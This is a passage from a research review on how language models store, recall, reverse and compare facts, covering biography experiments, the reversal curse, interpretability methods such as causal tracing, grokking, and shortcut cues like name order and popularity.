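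The fine-tuning method could be the cause, because low-rank adaptation changes the network only slightly, but retraining all the weights gave worse results, which counts against that explanation. The timing of the questions is harder to rule out. In the recall experiments, including questions in pretraining let the model recall facts that it could not recall when the questions came later. Allen-Zhu and Li tried this mixed training for inverse search but don't report trying it for classification or comparison, so their evidence on those two tasks covers only models first trained on the questions after learning the biographies.

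The luckiness order is arbitrary, and a model might find a natural order easier. The model did learn the arbitrary order, since it ranked 99.6% of pairs correctly with hints. GPT-4 also had trouble with a natural order. When Allen-Zhu and Li asked it which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was born earlier, it was right 52.3% of the time, below the 54.5% baseline for guessing. Still, Mehri and Schütze found that models build best on distinctions they already represent, which suggests that an arbitrary order may make the link harder to form.

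The main model has only 124 million weights, so its size may also be a cause. But the larger Mistral-style model, trained on 2.5 million people, still did better with hints. It scored 94.4% with hints and 73.2% without them at ranking majors, and 78.9% and 1.2% at subtraction. That model is also far smaller than commercial ones. Allen-Zhu and Li published examples of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B failing similar questions in October 2024, but a few examples do not give a failure rate, and both models are now old.

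Finally, the content of the hint mattered in this setting. A hint also gives the model extra forward passes before it answers, which might help whatever the words are, but filler words in place of the hint had no noticeable effect.

### When one part of a fact must come before another

The biography models sometimes need a kind of hint even to repeat facts from their training data. They gave full birth dates with almost perfect accuracy but usually failed to give the birth year alone, and they could name a person's employer and then its city but not the city first. Allen-Zhu and Li call these tasks partial and dual retrieval. They treat both failures as preliminary evidence that a model needs a chain of thought to manipulate stored knowledge, although the failures have different causes.

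The month and day of birth contain no information about the year, because the program that generated the biographies drew each at random. They help the model only because they came before the year in every biography. Shuffling the sentences doesn't change the order within the date.

The employer, by contrast, does determine the city. If the biographies always name the company first, the model can link the person to the company and the company to the city, so it never needs to link the person directly to the city. When a question asks for the city first, the model has to recall the company and use it to find the city without writing the company down.

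Shuffling the sentences solved this second problem. When some biographies put the city before the company, the model answered almost perfectly in both orders. It had presumably learned to connect the city directly with the person, without an intermediate step. Some apparent failures to manipulate a fact are therefore failures to store it in a form that can be retrieved from the name alone, and more varied training text can fix them. That explanation does not cover the ranking of majors, because those models could already name the major directly.

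### Inverse search fails for a different reason

The biographies always begin with the person's name, so a question that gives the attributes and asks for the name reverses the order in which the model learned them. Allen-Zhu and Li asked the model for first names and full names, giving it anything from a birth date alone to all six attributes. As in the other experiments, they trained the model on such questions about half of the people and tested it on the rest.

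Accuracy was near zero even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. It stayed near zero across 16 versions of the biographies, with larger models and up to 5 million people, and when the questions were part of pretraining. It rose only when the researchers rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the name, so the question no longer reversed the training order.

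Writing down facts first helps the model compare two people's majors because it can recall each major from the person's name. In this task, the model has to find the name itself, so it has nothing useful to write first unless it lists 100,000 people and checks each one's attributes.

This happens because training on "A is B" directly rewards the model for predicting B after A, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains. This training doesn't directly reward the model for predicting A after B. People who learn that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually also answer who the first woman in space was, but a model needs to have learned the fact in that direction too.

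Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) independently found the same failure and named it in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", with 30 paraphrases of each. Given the description, the largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time when the training sentences had put the description first, but never when they had put the name first. In the name-first case, it also gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Adding other facts to the training data in both orders did not help. Yet GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact if it was in the prompt.

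Tests on real facts show a milder version. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and got a correct answer for 79%. Given the parents it had named correctly, it identified the celebrity child 33% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could supply the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Novels are almost always quoted forwards, while many facts about celebrities appear online in both orders, which probably explains why the celebrity result is less extreme. However, nobody outside OpenAI can check the training data.

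Newer models do much better on encyclopaedic facts. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could directly answer 82.9% of forward questions and 74% of reverse ones about facts it had stored. Reasoning first reduced this gap from 9 percentage points to 2. These models can also recognise the right answer to a reverse question in a list, so reasoning may help by letting them write down candidates and check each in the forward direction. That would work for a question about which band first played at a certain club, because a model can think of likely bands, but not for a question whose answer is one of 100,000 invented people.

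#### Ways around the missing direction

GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one, but it could hardly ever find the preceding sentence in a novel. Allen-Zhu and Li observed that the model wrote down the verse's number, subtracted one, and recited the verse with the new number. This works without recalling the text backwards because online Bibles print verse numbers both before and after the text, so the model has learned to go from text to number and from number to text. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore suggest adding line numbers to other important documents.

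A more general remedy is to train on reversed text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the biographies both as written and with the word order reversed, keeping names and other multi-word entities intact. Accuracy at finding a full name from all six attributes rose from 0% to 99.0%. Accuracy from a birth date alone stayed at 0%, although a perfect search would name the right person about half the time, given that some people share a birth date.

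The birth date alone isn't enough for the model to recall the name because the reversed biographies put the name after all the attributes, so the model ties the name to all of them together. In the same way, the ordinary models trained on single biographies had tied the employer to all the text before it. The model trained on reversed text could give a person's full name but not the last name alone (0.3%). It needed to write the first name first, just as the other models needed to write the month and day before the year.

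Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested which part of such training makes it effective. They used fill-in-the-blank training, in which the model predicts words missing from a sentence and can use the words after the blank. On reverse questions about invented celebrities, BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4% accuracy with this training. A variant for ordinary left-to-right models gave 45.0%. When the researchers never blanked out the name that the reverse question asks for, both accuracies fell to 0%.

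Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the network's internal representations of the two were far apart. A linear classifier also could not reliably distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from that fact to certain other facts. These tests would miss a more complicated connection, though.

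In their slides, Allen-Zhu and Li call inverse search "impossible, period" unless the pretraining data contain the facts in reverse order. Later work makes this claim hard to defend for left-to-right models in general. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports overcoming the problem by adding regularising examples to the training data, and argues that even a one-layer transformer can then learn to reverse facts.

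### Reasoning can also help with simple recall

In the biography experiments, a hint helps a model use a fact it can already recall. Work on commercial and open models shows that writing before answering also helps them recall facts, even when the question has only one step. In models trained to reason, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not reliably recalled without it. For facts that did not appear to be stored, the figure was at most about 20%. This difference suggests that the models were not mainly guessing or working out answers from other knowledge. Reasoning helped most with rare facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 for those from the most-visited.

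In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) forced three open models to leave their reasoning empty and tested them on trivia and on questions from Google searches. Accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points on average, but the drop varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 60.1% to 45.2% on trivia, while a model with 1.5 billion weights fell only from 12.7% to 11.8%.

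The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B further, rewarding it for correct trivia answers without restricting how it reasoned. Its trivia score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its score on StrategyQA, whose questions depend on facts they do not mention, rose from 71.5% to 74.5%. The reasoning grew only slightly longer and did not look consistently better to the researchers. Often the trained model just reached the right answer sooner.

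*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why reasoning helps with questions that don't need to be worked out. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase once helped less than repeating it, so the gain did not come merely from switching the model into its reasoning mode. More filler helped only up to a point, and on the first set performance declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

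Filler had no effect in the biography experiments, but those tested whether a small model could use a fact, while Gekhman and colleagues tested whether a large one could find it. Gemini had also been through training that rewards useful reasoning, which may have taught it to use the extra passes. The biography result therefore doesn't establish a general rule that only the content of the added text matters.

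Content also matters. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts from Gemini's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with the question. This helped more than filler of similar length, even with reasoning switched off. In one example, Gemini could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly but succeeded when given a list of the first nine. Such a list only makes the needed fact easier to recall, whereas a hint in the biography experiments states it.

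In the biography experiments, recall was already almost perfect, so the gain from hints had to come from helping the model use the facts. When a commercial model reasons before comparing two obscure people, it may also recall facts that it would otherwise have missed, which makes it harder to tell why it succeeds.

False facts in a model's reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact with a web search. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, those with false facts were still correct less often, but the gap was much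 smaller.

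## What happens inside the network when it compares two stored facts?

When a model compares two majors without writing them down first, the only record of its intermediate steps is the numbers that each layer computes for each token. Researchers can read and alter some of these numbers, and their experiments suggest why a model may recall a fact during a forward pass but fail to use it before the pass ends. However, one small network learned to compare stored values reliably without writing anything first, so an explanation of the biography results also has to explain why that network succeeded.

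### How a model recalls one fact

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models, has two parts. The attention part lets a token take in information from the tokens before it. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's list of numbers. If x is that list, a the result from attention and m the result from the MLP, then after layer ℓ

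x(ℓ) = x(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

A layer can use anything that earlier layers have added, but not what later layers add in the same pass.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". One was a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the other was GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. They used about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and concluded that recall usually takes three steps:

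1. The early layers process the subject's name. At the name's last token, their MLPs add many attributes of the subject.
2. Attention carries the requested relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the sentence.
3. In the upper layers, attention uses the relation to pick out one attribute from the name and move it to the last token, where the model predicts "Apple".

The researchers used the logit lens to see what a token's numbers represent partway through the network. This technique applies the calculation that normally follows the last layer, which turns the numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens give a rough idea of what the network represents at that point. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens at a name were words associated with the subject on Wikipedia.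 Cancelling the contributions of ten early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

When researchers blocked attention from the last token to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence reduced it by 35–45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. Attention delivered the answer to the last token in 68.2% of the GPT-2 examples, so this is the usual route but not the only one. Before that point, the answer ranked only about 1,000th among the tokens that the logit lens found at the name, so the upper layers had to select it from everything else the model had recalled about the subject.

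Many of the attention components that held these links between subjects and attributes were in layers 24 to 45 of GPT-2's 48. If a model has to apply a function to the attribute after the attribute reaches the last token, it may have few layers left to do so.

### How models represent birth years and other numbers

Models represent birth years in a way that preserves their order. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B for six properties of well-known people and places, including birth year, population and latitude. They recorded the 5,120 numbers that represented each name about a third of the way through the network. They then looked for directions (fixed patterns of change across all these numbers) along which a property rises or falls.

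Seven directions were enough to explain 91% of the variation in the birth years that the model gave. The figure was at least 79% for every other property except elevation, where it was 43%. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) points out a general limitation of such methods, which is that a value researchers can calculate from a model's numbers may have no influence on its answers.

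Heinzerling and Inui therefore changed the numbers to see how the model's answers would change. The model correctly gave 1902 as the year the philosopher Karl Popper was born. As they moved the representation of his name further along one direction, the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012. The answers did not always change steadily. Along another direction, shifts towards earlier years first produced 1619, and stronger shifts produced 1888 and then 1815.

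El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested comparisons such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They chose people whose birth years Llama 3 8B could state, then shifted only the second person's representation along the birth-year direction. The model's yes-or-no answers flipped more often than when the shift was in a random direction. The same was true of death years, and of birth years in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. So these models use a stored year in a comparison without writing it down.

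The experiment doesn't show that language models compare two years properly. With the best of ten prompts, Llama 3 answered about 75% of questions about births and deaths correctly, but a model could score the same by looking at only one of the two people. The researchers shifted only the second person's year, so it is unclear how much the first person's year mattered. They also counted every changed answer as a success, even when the new year should not have changed it. For latitude, where the model was right at most 56% of the time, the shift had little more effect than a random one.

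Shifting the second person's representation changed answers only when done in roughly the first half of the network. After that, the later tokens had probably already received the birth year, so altering it at the name came too late. If so, the comparison would take place in the second half.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of measurements with units, reports that models represent the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, and that altering these representations steers the answer. A model may compute something similar when it compares two stored facts.

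### When recall comes too late

Two-hop questions show most clearly what happens when a model needs the result of one recall for its next step. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall John Lennon, who isn't named, before it can recall Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights do this. They copied the numbers a model had computed for a token into a separate prompt that makes the model describe them in words, and noted the layer at which each name first appeared.

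In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate name (John Lennon in the example) first became readable around layer 8 and the final answer (Yoko Ono) around layer 17, averaged over questions the model answered correctly. The researchers could read the intermediate name in only 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly, so these averages don't cover every question. In four of the six models, the intermediate name appeared later when the model answered incorrectly.

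Biran and colleagues suggest that the network sometimes recalls the first fact too late, after the layers that hold the second. The model can answer "The spouse of John Lennon is" because the name enters at the first layer and passes through all of them. If the model retrieves "John Lennon" only in a middle layer, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse.

They tested this with back-patching. They took a token's numbers from a later layer, inserted them at an earlier one, and let the forward pass continue, so that the recalled name passed through the earlier layers. Depending on the model and the token, this produced the right answer to 32–66% of the questions that the model had got wrong despite knowing both facts. The researchers counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked. Nobody could know in advance which pair would work, so back-patching is not a practical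 way to answer questions, but the result suggests that many failures came from where in the network the first fact appeared.

Judging whether someone was born in an even month similarly takes two steps, finding the month and then checking whether it is even. The same explanation would account for the gap between hinted and direct answers in the biography experiments. When the model has already written down the major, the major enters at the first layer, so the model can learn the luckiness order in its lower layers. In a direct answer, the major appears only partway up the network, and the layers above that point may never have learned the order.

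This is still an inference, because Biran and colleagues studied only two-hop questions, and Allen-Zhu and Li measured answers to comparisons without tracing them through the layers. The classifier from the recall experiments doesn't show whether the inference is correct, because it read the final layer's output, which no other token can use in that forward pass.

Comparing two facts should be easier in one respect than answering a two-hop question. A model can recall Anya's and Sabrina's birth months at the same time, in the same layers, because neither recall depends on the other.

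### A small network that learned to compare

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found a network that compares two stored facts. They trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. Each entity had 20 attributes, such as age, and each attribute was randomly assigned one of 20 ordered values, giving 20,000 basic facts.

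The model learned comparisons alongside these facts. Given an attribute and two entities, it had to predict one of three answers (for age, "younger", "older" or "contemporary"). Every entity, attribute, value and answer was a single token. The researchers never stated the order of the 20 values, so the model had to infer it from the comparisons.

The researchers set aside a random 10% of the basic facts, which the model learned but never saw in a training comparison. In the main experiment, the other 18,000 facts supplied 7.2 comparisons per fact, or about 130,000, which is less than 1% of the comparisons possible among them. One test then used new pairings of facts that had appeared in training comparisons, and a second test used the facts that had been set aside.

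The model passed both tests, but only through grokking, generalising long after it had fitted its training data. It first memorised the training comparisons and did poorly on new ones. With much more training on the same data, it learned to compare new pairings accurately, and eventually facts that had not appeared in any training comparison.

#### What the network does at each layer

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to read the values, and causal tracing to find out which of the network's internal numbers affected the answer. Causal tracing takes three steps:

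1. Run the model on an ordinary question and record the numbers at every layer.
2. Replace one input token, for example the first entity, so that the answer changes, and record the numbers again.
3. Repeat the ordinary run, but at one chosen layer and token insert the numbers from the second run. Check whether the answer changes.

The share of questions whose answer changes measures how strongly that point in the network affects the result. The researchers traced the route from question to answer by repeating the test at different points in the network and at different stages of training.

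In layers 0 to 5, the trained model recalls the value of each entity at that entity's own token. Replacing the first entity doesn't change what the model holds for the second at layer 5, so the model recalls the two values in parallel. Meanwhile, it prepares the three possible answers at the attribute's token. Layers 5 to 8 compare the two values and select an answer. During grokking, the two values gradually became readable at layer 5, and the first entity's value came to affect the answer much more strongly.

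This arrangement explains why the model could compare facts it had never used in a comparison. The lower layers store all values, whether or not they have appeared in comparisons, and the upper layers apply the same rule to whatever values they receive.

In a harder test, the model never saw some of the values and had to work them out from comparisons with other entities. For example, an entity that is older than one known entity and younger than another must have an age between theirs. The model answered 99.3% of these questions correctly, and when asked directly, it could state most of the values it had never been given. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the facts in their prompts, scored between 11.3% and 37.3%, where guessing gives 33.3%. Both are old models and had no training on the task, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do with facts in a prompt.

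### Why the same training fails for two-hop questions

Wang and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on composition, their term for two-hop questions. They used 2,000 entities and 40,000 basic facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and trained the model to answer questions such as "When was Barack's wife born?" They excluded 5% of the facts from all two-hop questions.

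The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new combinations of familiar facts was at most 9.2%. It approached 100% accuracy on these combinations after about 50 times as many steps. But on questions built from facts that had never appeared in a two-hop question, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

The route through the layers again suggests why. The model finds Michelle in layers 0 to 5 and her birth year in layers 5 to 8. It therefore needs a copy of "Michelle was born in 1964" in its upper layers, as well as the lower-layer copy it uses when someone asks about Michelle by name. Training creates the upper-layer copy only for facts that serve as the second step of some training question. Without that copy, the model can find Michelle but may be unable to then look up her birth year.

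A comparison needs only one copy of each fact because neither recall depends on the other. Wang and colleagues also found that when the model's lower and upper halves shared weights, it slowly learned to answer two-hop questions about the facts it had kept apart. This supports their explanation, since the shared layers can use a single copy in both steps.

### Why the balance of facts and comparisons matters

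Grokking happened faster when training included more derived facts, such as comparisons, for each basic fact. Wang and colleagues call this ratio φ. In the two-hop experiment with φ = 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data, so a high enough ratio almost removed the delay. In the comparison experiment, they tried ratios from 3.6 to 12.6, and higher ratios again led to faster generalisation.

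They explain this by how much the model has to store. With N basic facts, a model that memorises everything must store the N facts and φN derived ones:

memorising: N + φN = (1 + φ)N

A model that works out the answers to two-hop questions needs at most two copies of each basic fact:

two-hop rule: at most 2N

With φ = 7.2, memorising takes 8.2N entries and the rule takes at most 2N. By the same reasoning, comparison would take even less, since it needs only N facts and a table for the 20 × 20 = 400 possible pairs of values. Training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the solution that stores less. The model memorises first because that is quicker to learn, but weight decay gradually pushes it towards the rule.

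Two further results from the two-hop experiment fit this account. Stronger weight decay made grokking faster. Using more entities while keeping φ the same gave the model far more examples, but it still took just as many passes through the data to generalise, so the balance of the training data mattered rather than the amount.

Real text probably contains few derived facts for each basic one. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, studied a set of questions based on Wikipedia with about 0.5 derived facts per basic fact, too few for grokking. They used a language model to generate more facts of both kinds, then trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the same size as the main biography model. It reached almost 100% on comparison questions. Some of the generated facts were false but often still helped, presumably because the model could learn the rule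 from them just as well.

This is evidence that grokking isn't limited to entities with single-token names. But Abramov and colleagues' comparisons include questions about whether two things share a location or a release year, and checking whether two values match is simpler than putting 100 values in order.

### Why did comparison fail in the biography experiments?

Wang and colleagues' network compared stored values reliably, while the biography models compared months imperfectly and majors hardly at all. The two experiments differ in several ways, and the researchers varied only some of them.

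| Difference | Biography experiments | Wang and colleagues' comparisons | Varied in either study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model learns to compare | After learning the facts | While learning the facts | Not for comparison |
| Length of training | 50,000 steps of fine-tuning | Far past the point of fitting the data | Only by Wang and colleagues |
| Number of possible values | 12, 28 or 100 | 20 | Yes, in the biography experiments |
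| Names | Three-part names | One token | Yes, but only for two-hop questions |
| What the test holds back | All questions about a person | Single facts about an entity | No |

Multi-token names are unlikely to be the main cause. When Wang and colleagues repeated their two-hop experiment with two tokens per entity, like a first and last name, the model still generalised, though later. Abramov and colleagues' model also learned to compare Wikipedia entities, whose names have several tokens.

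The number of values can't explain the whole difference either. Wang and colleagues used 20 values, which is between the 12 months and 28 days that the small biography model couldn't rank reliably. The number of values may still explain why majors were so much harder than months. Ranking 100 majors means learning an order over 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs, compared with 400 in Wang and colleagues' experiment. They did not try 100 values, so it is unknown whether their network could have learned to rank that many.

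A shortage of comparisons also seems an unlikely cause. The biography models trained on 50,000 × 48 = 2.4 million text sequences. If each sequence contained at least one new pair, a model trained on 50,000 people saw at least 48 comparisons per person, well above the highest ratio that Wang and colleagues used. For parity, each person's month yields only one answer, so the ratio of derived to basic facts can't exceed 1, yet the model learned this task best. The ratio evidently doesn't predict success in the same way when the model learns the facts first and the questions later.

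Training length is a more plausible explanation. The biography models fitted their training questions completely, as Wang and colleagues' network did before it began to generalise. That network needed about 700,000 steps to reach high accuracy in the two-hop experiment, while each biography model received 50,000 steps of fine-tuning. These counts are not directly comparable because the batches and tasks differ. But Allen-Zhu and Li also used a tenth as much weight decay as Wang and colleagues, and they reduced the learning rate to a tenth of its starting value by the end of the run, both of which would tend to slow or prevent grokking. They don't report whether accuracy was still rising when training stopped.

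The order of training may matter even more. When a model learns facts and comparisons together, training can still move each value to a layer where the comparison can use it. Pretraining on biographies alone doesn't encourage this, since it only trains the model to reproduce the text. Later fine-tuning could not easily fix the problem, because it made small corrections to the attention and input layers but left the MLPs unchanged, and Geva and colleagues found that the MLPs supply most of a subject's attributes. Retraining all the weights would remove this restriction, but it gave worse results within the training time that Allen-Zhu and Li allowed.

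In the biography experiments, mixing questions into pretraining improved recall, but its effect on comparison is unknown. Learning facts and comparisons together is not enough for accurate comparison. Llama 3 8B's training text contained both, but its best score at comparing birth years was about 75%. Web text may contain too few comparisons, as Abramov and colleagues' figure of 0.5 comparisons per fact suggests.

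Wang and colleagues held out individual facts, so an entity whose age never appeared in a comparison would almost always have appeared in comparisons of other attributes. The people held out in the biography experiments had appeared in no question of the tested kind, and in many runs in no question at all. The biography test is therefore stricter, and a model could in principle pass Wang and colleagues' test but fail on an entity that has never appeared in a comparison.

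These results suggest that a transformer can compare stored facts in a single forward pass, but they don't show that ordinary pretraining and brief fine-tuning will teach it to do so. The most informative missing experiment would be to train a model on the biographies and the comparisons of majors together, for much longer, and then test it on people who weren't in any of the training comparisons.

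### Does the learned route work for new facts?

If a grokked network has learned a general rule, it should be able to apply that rule to facts it learns later, just as people who know how to compare ages can do so for someone they met this morning. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this for two-hop questions in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, using data built in the same way as Wang and colleagues'. They used looped models, which apply the same layers several times and can therefore learn to use facts that had never appeared in a two-hop question.

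They first tested what grokking adds. One model received no two-hop questions about the held-out facts. It fitted its training data after about 100,000 training steps, began to find the right intermediate entity over the next 200,000, and learned to give the right answer by about 1 million. A second model trained on extra two-hop questions that used each held-out fact, as the first hop in some and the second hop in others. Within 300,000 training steps, it was answering new questions in the same way.

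He et al. conclude that grokking does not create a new way of reasoning. They argue that the model learns this way of reasoning early, for facts that appear in many questions, and that grokking gradually extends it to the remaining facts. Measurements by Wang et al. partly support this. Their network could find the intermediate entity from the start of grokking, but this had little effect on its answers until later. Finding the entity and using it therefore seem to be separate abilities.

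The extra questions also make the comparison less even than it looks, because the second model saw every held-out fact used in two-hop questions, while the first had to generalise to facts it had never seen used this way. Grokking still achieved something that shorter training on the same data did not. He and colleagues accept this as a trade-off in which longer training can make up for a lack of examples.

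A sudden late rise in accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the expected route. When He and colleagues added only questions in which the held-out facts came second, accuracy followed the usual grokking curve, but the logit lens did not find the right intermediate entity in the middle layers. The lens can miss information that the model represents in another form, so this result alone would be weak evidence that the model took a different route. The model also did worse at combining new facts with old ones, which strengthens the case.

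To test whether the models could use new facts, the researchers fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts, together with 8,000 old facts and the two-hop questions that those old facts could answer. A model that had learned the expected route could use a new fact as the first step almost immediately. For example, if it had just learned who someone's wife was, it could give her birth year from an older fact. When the new fact was the second step, the model found the right intermediate entity but could not complete the answer without either another long period of training or many more examples.

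He and colleagues did not test comparison. Wang and colleagues' network recalls both facts in its lower layers when it compares them, much as a network recalls the first fact when it answers a two-hop question. New facts might therefore work in comparisons as readily as they did in the first step of He and colleagues' questions, but only if the model stores them in the same place and form as the old ones.

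## What do models trained on real text rely on when they compare two things?

When a model trained on ordinary text compares the lengths of two rivers, it may use the lengths it has stored, but it may also pick the more famous river or the one the question mentions first. Researchers can test this by prompting the same model for each length separately and checking whether its choice matches those answers. Often it doesn't, especially in small models, where the order of the two names tends to affect the choice more than the stored lengths do. Larger models rely more on the stored lengths.

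### Early tests with dates

In their 2023 test of GPT-4, Allen-Zhu and Li also asked the model to compare birth dates, again allowing only yes-or-no answers. For each of several periods, they drew 1,000 random pairs from the people whose birth dates GPT-4 knew and asked whether one was born before the other. GPT-4 was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, compared with 51.0% for guessing. For people born between 1900 and 1910, it was right 52.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

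Close dates are harder to compare because knowing roughly when each person lived is no longer enough to order most pairs. If births were spread evenly, the average gap between two people would be about 17 years in the longer period and less than four in the shorter one. GPT-4 could state the exact dates when asked, so it seems to have compared something vaguer. Even its 71.1% accuracy is below the 75% that a model could reach by considering only one of the two people.

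Allen-Zhu and Li suggest instead that the score depends on how many relevant examples GPT-4 saw in training. Their test cannot distinguish between these explanations. As with the birth months, GPT-4 may also have had too little practice at the task itself.

*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) asked six models, including GPT-4, which of two historical events happened first. The models could date events reasonably well but had difficulty ordering them. However, some pairs came from the same year, so the models needed the month or day to order them. Their accuracy at dating events fell by 27–75% when they had to give the full date instead of the year, so some of the ordering errors may come from not knowing the exact dates.

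*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) avoided this problem by using only events that the model had already dated correctly. GPT-4.1 put all 20 test pairs in the right order. The pool had one event for each year of the twentieth century, so the events in a pair were about 33 years apart on average, which makes them much easier to compare than two people born in the same decade.

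### Comparing a model's choices with its own numbers

Accuracy alone doesn't show how a model reached its answers, so Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, 2025) compared each model's choices with the numbers it gave when asked directly. They took ten attributes from Wikidata, a free database of facts: atomic number, building height, city population, country population, mountain elevation, pepper hotness, social media followers, river length, stadium capacity and university enrolment. For most of these, they used about 1,000 of the best-known entities.

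They paired each entity with one random partner from the upper half of the ranking and one from the lower half, so the pairs ranged from near ties to large differences. They tested ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion weights.

The researchers gave each model twelve prompts per pair. They used three wordings to ask which entity had the higher value and three to ask which had the lower, and presented each wording with the names in both orders. They told the model to answer directly, with only a name. They also used three wordings to ask for each entity's value and kept the reply in which the model was most confident.

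Suppose the river Alder is 300 km long and the river Bryn is 200 km long. The table shows four ways a model could respond when asked which is longer.

| Model's own lengths (Alder, Bryn) | Direct choice | Is the choice correct? | Do the numbers give the correct order? | Does the choice fit the numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 km, 190 km | Alder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 280 km, 190 km | Bryn | No | Yes | No |
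| 150 km, 190 km | Alder | Yes | No | No |
| 150 km, 190 km | Bryn | No | No | Yes |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of direct choices that are correct. Numerical accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model's own numbers put the two things in the right order, even if the numbers are wrong. Internal consistency is the share of direct choices that match the order given by those numbers.

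Numerical accuracy was consistently well above pairwise accuracy, so the models would have done better by following their own numbers. The smallest models' direct choices were barely better than chance. Larger models chose more accurately, but not always because they had better numbers. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much larger models, yet their direct choices were less accurate.

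Some details of the method favour the numerical answers. When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers' program used the one closest to the truth. The researchers also kept only the most confident of three numerical replies, but counted each of the twelve direct choices separately. They dropped questions without a usable answer, which for Llama 3 8B removed 11.4% of questions on average and 47.6% for one attribute, and may have left it with easier facts. The true gap between numerical and pairwise accuracy may therefore be smaller than reported.

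### Order, fame and word association

Lehmann and colleagues tested three surface cues, meaning features that can influence a choice without the model using either value:

- **Order of mention.** The model may favour the first or the second name in the question.
- **Popularity.** It may favour the better-known entity, which the researchers identified from page views.
- **Word association.** It may favour an entity whose name tends to appear near words such as "longest" or "biggest".

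To measure word association, they used an existing set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. For each attribute, they averaged the vectors of five words for high values to get v⁺ and of five words for low values to get v⁻. An entity with vector e then received the score

cos(e, v⁺ − v⁻),

which is higher when e points more towards the "high" words. This score can mislead. For example, it ranks the Red Fort in Delhi (33 m) above the Colonius tower in Cologne (266 m).

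Popularity and word association often lead to the right answer, which makes relying on them hard to distinguish from knowledge. The more popular country in a pair had the larger population 68% of the time, and the more popular river was longer 61% of the time. But the more popular chemical element had the higher atomic number only 24% of the time, because light elements such as carbon and oxygen are the best known. The two cues also overlap. Mount Everest, for example, is both famous and often described as the tallest mountain.

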